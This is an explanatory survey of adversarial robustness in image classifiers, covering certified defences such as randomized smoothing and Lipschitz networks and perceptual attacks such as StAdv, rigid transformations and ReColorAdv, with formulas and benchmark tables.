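In spring 2026, the leading L2 model in the RobustBench tables had a robust accuracy of 84.97% on CIFAR-10, measured using AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5. Its clean accuracy was 95.54%. The ordinarily trained network in the same table, which is smaller, had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

Progress has been slow here too. The best entry from 2020 scored 80.53%, and the leading model dates from 2023. The L2 table lists 20 robust models, compared with 75 in the L-infinity table, so fewer researchers have tried to improve on its results.

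The paper behind the leading model also has an L-infinity entry with the same architecture, a WideResNet-70-16. It scores 70.69% at 8/255, about 14 points less than the L2 model at 0.5. The L2 test therefore seems easier at the standard limits, which fits how little each value can change under a limit of 0.5 when an attacker spreads the change across the image.

### Randomized smoothing

A certificate proves that no image within a given distance changes the label, so unlike a score under attack, it still holds when someone finds a better attack. Exact methods can determine whether any given image has a harmful perturbation, but Cohen and colleagues report that these methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate numbers that a network computes). Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size and design because it needs only the labels they return.

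It turns a base classifier into a smoothed one as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ and train the base classifier on images with that much noise.
2. Make many copies of the image to be classified, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
3. Label each copy with the base classifier and return the most common label.
4. From the counts, compute a lower bound $p_A$ on the probability of the most common label and an upper bound $p_B$ on the probability of any other.
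5. Compute the certified radius.

The radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share $p$ of the distribution below it. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, the label "cat" has a probability of at least 0.9, and every other label has a probability of at most 0.1. The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.64 can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. If the bounds were 0.99 and 0.01, the radius would be 1.16.

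The training in step 1 matters because an ordinary network handles heavy noise badly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for a related method, with a limit on the sum of absolute changes instead of the L2 norm. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 60.4% with training on noisy images and 12.8% without it.

### Why Gaussian noise gives an L2 guarantee

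The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ, but the old and new clouds still overlap. The base classifier labels 90% of the old cloud "cat", so it must also label much of the new cloud "cat".

To get a guarantee, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst base classifier that would still label 90% of the old cloud "cat". With two classes, its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, with all the "cat" images on the side that the cloud is moving away from. After the move, the probability of "cat" is

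$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $p_A$ at 0.9 and σ at 0.5, a perturbation of norm 0.5 reduces this probability to 0.61, so the prediction is still "cat". At a norm of 0.64, the probability falls to 0.5 and the prediction is no longer guaranteed.

The formula depends only on the length of δ because Gaussian noise with the same σ for every value spreads equally in all directions, so the overlap between the clouds is the same whichever way the attacker moves the image. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is the largest possible. For any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same probabilities has a smoothed answer that changes. If nothing more is known about the network, the set that smoothing can certify is exactly an L2 ball.

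### What the noise and the sampling cost

More noise allows a larger radius but also hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet:

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at a radius of 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at a radius of 1.0, and 19% at 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at a radius of 3.0 |

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. At a σ of 0.5, the noise on a 224-by-224 image has an L2 norm of about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. Larger images can tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels show much the same content, so the noise partly averages out.

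The number of noisy copies sampled also limits the certified radius. Even if the base classifier gives all 10,000 copies the same label, the true probability of that label could be as low as 0.9993, because all 10,000 would still agree about once in a thousand trials. At 99.9% confidence and a σ of 0.5, the certified radius is therefore at most about 1.6. Using 100,000 copies would raise this limit only to about 1.9.

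Hu and colleagues point out that certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, so most researchers test at most 1,000 images. The method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reduces the computation nearly tenfold. Hu and colleagues also object that up to 0.1% of certificates may be false, which they consider unacceptable where security is critical. That standard seems too strict for most uses, since an attacker who ignores the L2 limit is probably a greater risk than a false certificate.

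### Networks with a limited response

The main alternative avoids sampling by limiting how fast a network's output can change. A network has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the output by more than $Kd$. With two classes, the sign of a single output $f(x)$ decides the label, and the certified radius is $|f(x)|/K$. If the output is 0.3 and $K$ is 1, no perturbation shorter than 0.3 can change the label.

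Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid $K$ for the whole network, but it is usually far too large to be useful. Hu and colleagues instead build their network, LipNeXt, from operations whose constant is 1. Most of its weights form orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Other operations shift features to neighbouring positions, which also preserves length. The resulting certificates hold with certainty and do not require thousands of noisy copies.

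### Certified results beside the leaderboard

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks give the best certified L2 results. The table compares LipNeXt with the leading RobustBench model and the 2019 smoothed classifier:

| Dataset | L2 budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
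|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | proof |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 68.6% | proof |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% | proof |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | RobustBench leader | 95.54% | 84.97% | AutoAttack |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | proof |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | proof |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing (2019) | 57% | 37% | proof, with a small chance of error |

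The CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt has 512 million parameters, and its training set includes synthetic images. The best earlier Lipschitz network in Hu and colleagues' comparison, from 2025, reached 54.5% at a budget of 0.42, so the latest gain there is small. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate 2-billion-parameter network for each budget. At 1.0, LipNeXt remains well behind the smoothed classifier from 2019. Researchers have since improved smoothing by using diffusion models, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification.

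*LiST* (2026) notes that a model's true robust accuracy at a given budget lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. The table does not give this range for any single model. It shows that LipNeXt's true robust accuracy is at least 55.8% at a budget of 0.42, and that the RobustBench leader's is at most 84.97% at 0.5. The 29-point gap between these figures therefore includes both a difference between the networks and the uncertainty that each kind of test leaves.

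An L2 certificate also covers L-infinity perturbations, up to a smaller limit. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% at an L2 radius of 0.42 on CIFAR-10 holds for every L-infinity perturbation of up to about 1.9/255, because changing every input value by that much stays within the L2 radius. Covering the standard L-infinity limit of 8/255 this way would require a certified L2 radius of 1.74, about four times as large.

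## Small warps of the image (StAdv)

A photograph shifted by one pixel looks the same to a person, yet the shift can exceed the L-infinity and L2 limits many times over. StAdv searches for changes of this kind by moving the content of an image small distances that vary from place to place, as if the picture were printed on rubber and gently stretched. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues explain that an object's appearance in a picture depends on its lighting and material, and on its geometry. Earlier attacks mostly changed the lighting and material, while StAdv changes the geometry instead.

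### The flow field

StAdv gives every pixel of the altered image a flow vector $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$. The pixel in column $u$ and row $v$ takes its value from the point $(u+\Delta u,\ v+\Delta v)$ in the original image. Because the vectors point from the altered image back to the original, every pixel gets exactly one value and the warp leaves no holes. A pixel's red, green and blue values move together, so the attacker chooses 2,048 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3,072 in an L-infinity attack.

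The vector usually points to a position between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then takes an average of the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the closer ones:

$$x'_i = \sum_{q}\, x_q\,(1-|u_i-u_q|)\,(1-|v_i-v_q|)$$

Here $(u_i, v_i)$ is the position that pixel $i$ reads from, and $q$ runs over the four neighbours. Take an invented grey image, in which the pixel in column 10 and row 20 has the flow vector (0.3, −0.4). It reads from column 10.3 and row 19.6:

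| Neighbour (column, row) | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 19 | 100 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 28 |
| 11, 19 | 200 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 24 |
| 10, 20 | 50 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 21 |
| 11, 20 | 150 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 27 |

A movement of half a pixel has raised the pixel's value from 50 to 100. Reading from another 0.1 pixels to the right would raise it by 10 more. Because the value changes smoothly with the movement, the attacker can compute how the loss changes with each flow vector and follow the gradient, as in a pixel attack.

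An average of four values can't be brighter or darker than all of them, so a warp never pushes pixel values outside the valid range. It also has no effect where neighbouring pixels are equal, as in a plain patch of sky, and has most influence along edges. Xiao and colleagues found that the flows were usually larger near edges, and that in a photograph of a mountain bike nearly 90% of them were concentrated on the bike.

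### The smoothness penalty

If every pixel could read from anywhere nearby, the result would often look scrambled. StAdv discourages this by charging for differences between neighbouring flow vectors:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

where $N(p)$ is the set of pixels next to pixel $p$. If one pixel has the flow vector (0.3, −0.4) and its neighbour stays still, the difference between them costs 0.5. If both have the vector (0.3, −0.4), it costs nothing.

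The penalty therefore measures how uneven a warp is, not how far the content moves, so shifting the whole picture by ten pixels would add no penalty. The square root also makes the penalty for one abrupt jump of a whole pixel the same as for ten gradual steps of 0.1 pixels in the same direction, so the attack can still produce a sharp break if it helps enough.

### The combined objective

The attack looks for the flow field $f$ that minimises

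$$L_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau\,L_{\text{flow}}(f)$$

The first term measures how far the attack is from producing a chosen wrong label $t$. With logits $z$ for the warped image, it is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\ 0\right)$$

If the target's logit is 3 and the highest other logit is 5, this term is 2. Once the target's logit is the highest, the term is 0 and the optimiser only has to reduce the roughness of the warp. The constant $\tau$ sets the relative weight of the two aims, and Xiao and colleagues used 0.05 in their main experiments. They optimised with L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the objective curves.

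Later attacks also warp images with a flow field but optimise it differently. *SSTA* (2023) restricts the warp to a selected region and optimises it with AdamW, a common neural-network optimiser. *STBA* (2024) warps only the fine detail of an image and is a black-box attack, because it estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

### Success rates and adversarially trained models

StAdv almost always made ordinary networks predict the wrong label the attacker had chosen. Its success rate was at least 99.95% on three MNIST networks, and 99.56% and 98.84% on two CIFAR-10 networks.

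Xiao and colleagues then tested networks trained on L-infinity attacks, with limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success rates against the networks trained with PGD:

| Network | One-step attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 48.38% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.82% |
| MNIST, model C | 2.1% | 0.98% | 28.13% |
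| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.90% | 31.6% |

StAdv succeeded more often than the two pixel attacks in every row, but the numbers probably understate the strength of all three. Xiao and colleagues appear to have made the images on the ordinary networks and then shown them to the adversarially trained ones. The low success rates of the pixel attacks suggest this too, because images made on another network are usually much less effective than a direct attack. When Laidlaw and colleagues later attacked an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network directly with a bounded StAdv, the network's accuracy fell to 4.8%.

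Blurring was a weak defence. Replacing each pixel with the average of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood restored accuracy on warped CIFAR-10 images to only 45% and 50% on the two networks. When the attacker treated the blur as part of the network, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

### The human study

To check whether the warps looked natural, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online participants pairs of images, each a photograph and its warped version. Participants saw each pair for two seconds and then chose the more realistic image. They picked the warped one in 47.01% of trials (± 1.96 points), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

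This is good evidence that the warps left few visible flaws. It doesn't show that people saw no difference, because two images can look different and equally realistic. The warps were also tiny, with a root-mean-square displacement of about 0.0002 on the ImageNet-style photographs. The unit is unclear, but this is less than a tenth of a pixel on any plausible scale, so the study is weak evidence about the larger warps that later benchmarks allow.

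### From a penalty to a budget

The original attack has no hard budget. A larger $\tau$ penalises rough warps more heavily, but no warp is ruled out at any value of $\tau$, so there is no perturbation set and robust accuracy is undefined. A success rate near 100% then means only that, for nearly every image, some warp fools the classifier, perhaps a large one.

Later benchmarks added a limit ε on the flow. Laidlaw and colleagues used limits of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 on ImageNet-100. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a CIFAR-10 leaderboard for robustness to several attacks, used twenty limits from 0.005 to 0.1. It also kept the smoothness penalty, with $\tau$ set to 0.0025/ε. When ε is 0.05, $\tau$ is 0.05, the original value. When ε is 0.1, the penalty is half as strong, so the higher limit allows warps that are both larger and rougher.

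Neither paper states the unit of ε. The likeliest reading is that it limits each horizontal and vertical displacement, in coordinates that run from −1 at one edge of the image to 1 at the other. PyTorch, the software that Laidlaw and colleagues used, specifies sampling positions this way. The full width is then 2 units, and a budget of 0.05 is 2.5% of it:

| ε | CIFAR-10 (32 pixels wide) | ImageNet (224 pixels wide) |
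|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 pixels | 2.8 pixels |
| 0.05 | 0.8 pixels | 5.6 pixels |
| 0.1 | 1.6 pixels | 11.2 pixels |

If ε were a number of pixels, 0.1 would mean a tenth of a pixel. Laidlaw and colleagues found that viewers called 37% of image pairs different at this limit, which seems unlikely for such a small shift. The conversion is still an inference, so comparing scores from different programs requires checking their coordinates first.

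### Why a small warp leaves the L-infinity set

Suppose a black region meets a white one along a vertical edge. If the black pixel next to the edge takes its value from a point half a pixel to the right, it gets the average of black and white, which is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. This change of 127.5/255 is about sixteen times the L-infinity limit of 8/255. To stay within that limit, the point could shift by only 8/255 of a pixel, or about 0.03 pixels.

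Conversely, a warp can't reproduce most L-infinity perturbations, so neither set of perturbations contains the other. For example, faint noise on a plain background is well within the L-infinity limit, but no flow field can create it, because the pixels available to sample there all have the same value.

### Scores under the bounded attack

An ordinary network has no resistance to bounded StAdv. Laidlaw and colleagues measured 0.0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, and then trained networks on StAdv itself:

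| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | StAdv at the test limit | 86.2% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | StAdv at twice the test limit | 83.9% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | StAdv | 77.1% | 65.3% (at 0.05) |

At a limit of 0.1, the success rate against StAdv-trained ImageNet-100 networks was 55.4%, which leaves 44.6% accuracy.

Doubling the training limit on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy by 22 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that training on a wider range of warps helps a network resist warps of new images. The higher limit may also have made up for a weaker search during training, where their attack took only 10 steps, compared with 200 in the test.

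These scores are less certain than those on the L-infinity leaderboard because a stronger search might lower them. Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack for L-infinity and L2 but a single attack for StAdv, and Dai and colleagues ran StAdv for only 20 steps. Dai and colleagues still found that StAdv and Elastic, a related attack that also moves pixels, were generally the hardest of nine attack types for existing defences.

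### Rotation and translation

A warp can also be the same rigid movement for the whole picture. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, gave the attacker just three numbers: an angle $\theta$, a horizontal shift $\delta u$ and a vertical shift $\delta v$. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), a pixel moves from $(u, v)$ to

$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\delta u\\ \delta v\end{pmatrix}$$

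The rotations were limited to 30° in either direction and the shifts to roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. These changes are easy to see, but they don't alter what the picture shows.

Three numbers are few enough for a grid search. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations per image, and compared the result with weaker searches on ordinarily trained networks:

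| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random choice | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Full grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as well as a single random guess. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks where a gradient search can get stuck. With only three numbers to adjust, the search often has no direction left in which the loss still rises, whereas a search over thousands of pixel values usually does. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search works best for these transformations. A finer grid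 of 7,500 combinations reduced accuracy only slightly further, so the coarser grid seems to find most of the failures.

Rotating a picture cuts off its corners and leaves black gaps, which might explain some of the errors. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on the padded images. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

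Random rotations and shifts during training raised accuracy under the grid search to 58.90% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.90% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised it further, to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet. Combining this training with a vote over several randomly moved copies of each test image gave the best results, about 82% and 56%. Training on L-infinity attacks hardly helped, and the CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored 6.02%.

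Dai and colleagues, by contrast, found whole-image warps much easier to resist than StAdv, so they left them out of their ranking. But their test was milder. They let each entry of the warp matrix change by at most 0.1, which allows a rotation of about 6°, and they searched with PGD, the kind of method that had failed for Engstrom and colleagues.

If 0.05 has the meaning inferred above, the StAdv budget allows a rotation of only about 3° and a shift of 0.8 pixels on CIFAR-10. Most of the movements that Engstrom and colleagues tested are therefore outside the bounded StAdv set, although a smoothness penalty alone would not limit the size of a shift.

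### Wasserstein-bounded attacks

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) instead measures movement with the Wasserstein distance, which is the work needed to turn one image into another by moving brightness between pixels. In the simplest version, moving 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel takes as much work as moving 5% by two pixels. Small shifts count as small changes, as in StAdv, but the attacker can also spread one pixel's brightness over several others, which needn't look like a warp.

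The projection step of PGD is difficult because finding the nearest image within the limit is itself an optimisation problem. Wong and colleagues solve it approximately by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) compares these projections with exact distances and reports that they stop well short of the permitted limit. Robustness scores based on the original attack are therefore too high.

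### Which real changes the family resembles

Several everyday changes in geometry look like a smooth flow field. A wide-angle lens bends straight lines, most strongly near the corners. A slight change of viewpoint moves nearby objects a little more than distant ones. Cloth, faces and other soft objects change shape. People also write digits differently, and Xiao and colleagues think this is why people barely notice the warps on MNIST.

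StAdv can't reproduce a larger change of viewpoint, because that would reveal surfaces the original picture doesn't show, and StAdv can only sample pixel values that are already there. For the same reason, it can't change the lighting or add an object. With a tight budget, it also can't move a car across the frame. The attack has no model of three-dimensional space, so it can also produce pictures that no camera would take, such as a building with one slightly wavy wall.

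## One colour change applied to the whole image (ReColorAdv)

ReColorAdv changes the colours of pixels without moving them, whereas StAdv moves pixels but can't change the lighting. ReColorAdv applies one rule to the whole image, so if the rule makes a certain red slightly lighter, every pixel of that red becomes lighter by the same amount.

Laidlaw and Feizi call this a functional threat model. For an image with pixels $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the attacker chooses a single function $f$ and produces

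$$(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \to (f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

L-infinity and L2 attacks are additive instead. They choose a separate change for every pixel:

$$(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \to (x_1+\delta_1, \ldots, x_n+\delta_n)$$

A functional attacker has less freedom than one who can change each pixel separately, but can make larger changes before the picture looks wrong. Pixels that start with the same colour still match after the change, so a plain wall stays plain, and most edges and shading remain.

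Laidlaw and Feizi put two limits on the function. No colour may move far, and similar colours should move in similar ways, so that if green becomes lighter, yellow-green does too.

### How the attack builds the function

ReColorAdv defines $f$ at a grid of control points in colour space, each with its own shift. Colours between control points get a weighted average of the surrounding shifts. Take an invented grey image, with control points at 100, 150 and 200 and shifts of +20, +10 and 0:

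| Pixel | Original | Calculation | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | on a control point | +20 | 120 |
| B | 100 | on a control point | +20 | 120 |
| C | 120 | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 | +16 | 136 |
| D | 175 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 | +5 | 180 |

A and B have to change together, even if making one lighter and the other darker would fool the classifier more easily. In a colour image, each colour lies in a small box with eight control points at its corners, and the attack averages the shifts at all eight, which is called trilinear interpolation.

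The colour space can be ordinary RGB or CIELUV, which has one number for lightness (L) and two for colour (U and V). Distances in CIELUV roughly match how different two colours look to a person, while distances in RGB match poorly. In one of Laidlaw and Feizi's examples, the RGB version left bright green patches that the CIELUV version did not.

The CIELUV attack works as follows:

1. Convert the image to CIELUV and scale each component to a range from 0 to 1.
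2. Set up a grid with 16 levels of L and 32 levels each of U and V.
3. Recolour the image using the current shifts, convert it back to RGB and classify it.
4. Compute the gradient with respect to the shifts and take a step with Adam, a common optimiser.
5. Clip each component of each shift to the budget.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 300 rounds and keep the result with the lowest loss.

Clipping the control points is enough to keep every pixel within the budget, because an average of eight permitted shifts is also permitted. The grid has fewer levels of L because a grid with more levels sometimes changed light and dark versions of a colour very differently. For example, it might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

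The attack minimises

$$\max\left(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\ 0\right) + \lambda \sum_{j}\sum_{k \in N(j)} \|s_j - s_k\|_2$$

where $z$ is the logits for the recoloured image, $y$ the correct label, $s_j$ the shift at control point $j$, and $N(j)$ its neighbours in the grid. The first term is the correct label's lead over its closest rival. (Laidlaw and Feizi print these two logits in the opposite order, which would reward correct answers and is presumably a slip.) The second term is StAdv's smoothness penalty, with colour shifts in place of flow vectors and a weight $\lambda$ of 0.05.

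The grid makes the colour change flexible, even though the same function applies to every pixel. It has 16,384 control points with three numbers each, or 49,152 numbers in total, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072. Many control points are too far from any colour in the image to affect it. But clearly different colours can still shift in different directions, and only the smoothness penalty discourages this.

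### The standard budget

The usual budget is 0.06 for each CIELUV component, or 0.1 for each RGB channel. The RGB budget allows a change of about 25 levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

The CIELUV budget is less clear. Laidlaw and Feizi write that 0.06 allows a change of 6 units in L and 3 units in U and V, because people notice changes in colour more than changes in lightness. But their scaling formula divides U and V by 200, so 0.06 equals 12 units in those two channels. Only the released code can show which limit the experiments used.

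The difference matters when comparing ReColorAdv with the pixel-based limits. The table gives the size of the perturbation when every pixel in a CIFAR-10 image shifts by the same amount. The CIELUV rows assume a uniform mid-grey image because the conversion to RGB depends on the starting colour.

| Uniform shift | Largest change per value | Multiple of 8/255 | L2 norm | Multiple of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
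| RGB, all channels by 0.1 | 25.5 levels | 3.2 | 5.5 | 11 |
| CIELUV, L by 6 units | about 15 levels | 1.9 | 3.4 | 7 |
| CIELUV, U by 12 units | about 15 levels | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4 |
| CIELUV, U by 3 units | about 4 levels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A full shift in lightness and a shift of 12 units in U are both far outside the two standard limits. A shift of 3 units in U is well within the L-infinity limit and close to the L2 limit. On ImageNet, each shift is twice as large a multiple of the L-infinity limit, because that limit is half as large (4/255). The L2 norms are seven times as large because each image has 49 times as many values.

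ReColorAdv can't reproduce most L-infinity noise either, because it changes all pixels of the same colour in the same way, so neither perturbation set contains the other.

Laidlaw and Feizi describe changes at the RGB budget as "almost indistinguishable" from the original. A later study by Laidlaw and colleagues suggests otherwise for the CIELUV budget. Viewers saw an ImageNet-100 photograph and its recoloured version for one second each, with a short blank screen between them, and said whether the two were the same. The attacks targeted a network trained on ReColorAdv:

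| Budget | Pairs that viewers called different | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 14% | 14.8% |
| 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
| 0.12 | 75% | 71.1% |

Viewers called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, which means many of them did notice the change at 0.06. The recoloured pictures didn't necessarily look unnatural, though.

### Results for ReColorAdv alone

ReColorAdv reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0% when run in the CIELUV colour space and to 5.9% in RGB. Adversarial training on the CIELUV attack raised robust accuracy to 45.8%, with a clean accuracy of 88.7%.

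Laidlaw and colleagues later got better results with a ResNet-50:

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 94.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ReColorAdv at the test budget | 93.4% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ReColorAdv at twice the test budget | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | ordinary | 89.1% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | ReColorAdv at the test budget | 90.1% | 69.3% |

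The larger network may explain part of the improvement over 45.8%. The training also differed, since Laidlaw and Feizi started from an already trained network and used attacked images for only half of each batch.

Training on ReColorAdv lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 points, compared with 8 points for L-infinity training in the same experiments, and raises it by a point on ImageNet-100. Ordinary training often includes random colour changes to add variety, and training on ReColorAdv may have a similar benefit.

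As with StAdv, a stronger search could lower these scores. When Laidlaw and Feizi increased the attack from 100 to 300 steps, the accuracy of their ReColorAdv-trained network fell from 50.2% to 45.8%. Accuracy also depends on the colour space. With 100 steps, an ordinary network kept 8.2% accuracy in RGB, 4.4% in CIELUV, and 2.1% in an approximation of HSV, which describes colours by hue, saturation and value (a measure of brightness). Laidlaw and Feizi still preferred CIELUV because HSV doesn't match human perception well.

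Converting every image to black and white before classifying it hardly helped as a defence. An ordinary network with this conversion had an accuracy of 88.3% on clean images and 4.1% under attack, and the latter was only about one percentage point higher than without the conversion. Grey images still show changes in lightness, and ReColorAdv can change lightness as well as colour.

### Combining colour, warps and noise

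Laidlaw and Feizi also combined ReColorAdv with StAdv and with L-infinity noise of up to 8/255. The combined attack applies the changes one after another and optimises all their settings together. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for an ordinary network, a network trained on all three attacks at once, and a network trained with TRADES on L-infinity noise only. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

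| Attack | Ordinary | Trained on all three | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 3.0% | 17.2% | 59.2% |
| Noise | 0.0% | 7.3% | 53.6% |
| StAdv | 0.9% | 3.5% | 26.6% |
| ReColorAdv and noise | 0.0% | 5.5% | 22.0% |
| ReColorAdv and StAdv | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.5% |
| StAdv and noise | 0.0% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| All three | 0.0% | 3.6% | 5.7% |

The effect is clearest in the TRADES column, because the network has some resistance to each attack alone. Its accuracy is above 50% under either ReColorAdv or noise, but only 22.0% when the attacker uses both.

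The drop is too large to be explained only by the two attacks fooling the network on different images. The network classifies 84.4% of images correctly without an attack. ReColorAdv alone lowers this by 25.2 points, and noise alone lowers it by 30.8 points. Even if the two attacks never fooled the network on the same image, 28.4% of images would withstand both attacks used separately. Only 22.0% withstand the combination, so at least 6.4% of the test images withstand each attack alone but fail when the attacker combines them.

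The combination can do this because it reaches images that neither attack can produce alone. Laidlaw and Feizi prove this for a simple case, in which the functional attack makes a whole grey image lighter or darker by a percentage. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.50 and 0.80, the attacker may darken the image by 10%, and noise may then change each pixel by 0.03:

| | First pixel | Second pixel |
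|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| After darkening by 10% | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| After adding noise to the first pixel | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Neither noise nor darkening alone can produce the final image, because the second pixel changed by 0.08, more than the noise limit, and the first pixel is 4% darker while the second is 10% darker. The proof requires only one pixel brighter than the noise limit divided by the darkening limit, here 0.3, so it covers almost any photograph.

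Having more images to choose from helps the attacker because the effects of a colour change and noise can add up. A colour change may bring an image close to being misclassified, and a little noise can then cause the error. Adding noise to a colour change had little effect on LPIPS, and sometimes reduced it, so by this measure the stronger attack was not much more visible.

The network trained on all three attacks scored 3.6% under the full combination, less than the TRADES network, which never trained on colour changes or warps. The training attack may have been too weak, since it ran for only 100 steps. Accuracy under the full combination was 8.8% at 100 steps, so the training attack was noticeably easier than the one in the test.

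### Other colour attacks

Several other attacks also change colours, but they hold different things fixed.

The simplest functional attack, from *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018), shifts the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation by another, leaving value in HSV fixed. It tries up to 1,000 random combinations of these two numbers, starting with small changes in saturation. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first random hue shift was enough to make the network misclassify more than 14% of images. Training on randomly shifted images raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points.

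These figures aren't comparable with ReColorAdv scores because the hue can move anywhere on the colour wheel. Laidlaw and Feizi object that the results include green skies and purple grass. *ImageNet-UA* also has an HSV attack. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) sets a separate interval for each of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and uses gradients to search each one, which gives this type of attack a definite perturbation set.

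Bhattad and colleagues proposed another attack, cAdv, in 2019. It keeps the lightness of the image but removes the original colours, then controls a colourisation network, a program that adds plausible colours to black-and-white pictures, so that the recoloured image fools the classifier. Pixels that start with the same colour can end up with different ones.

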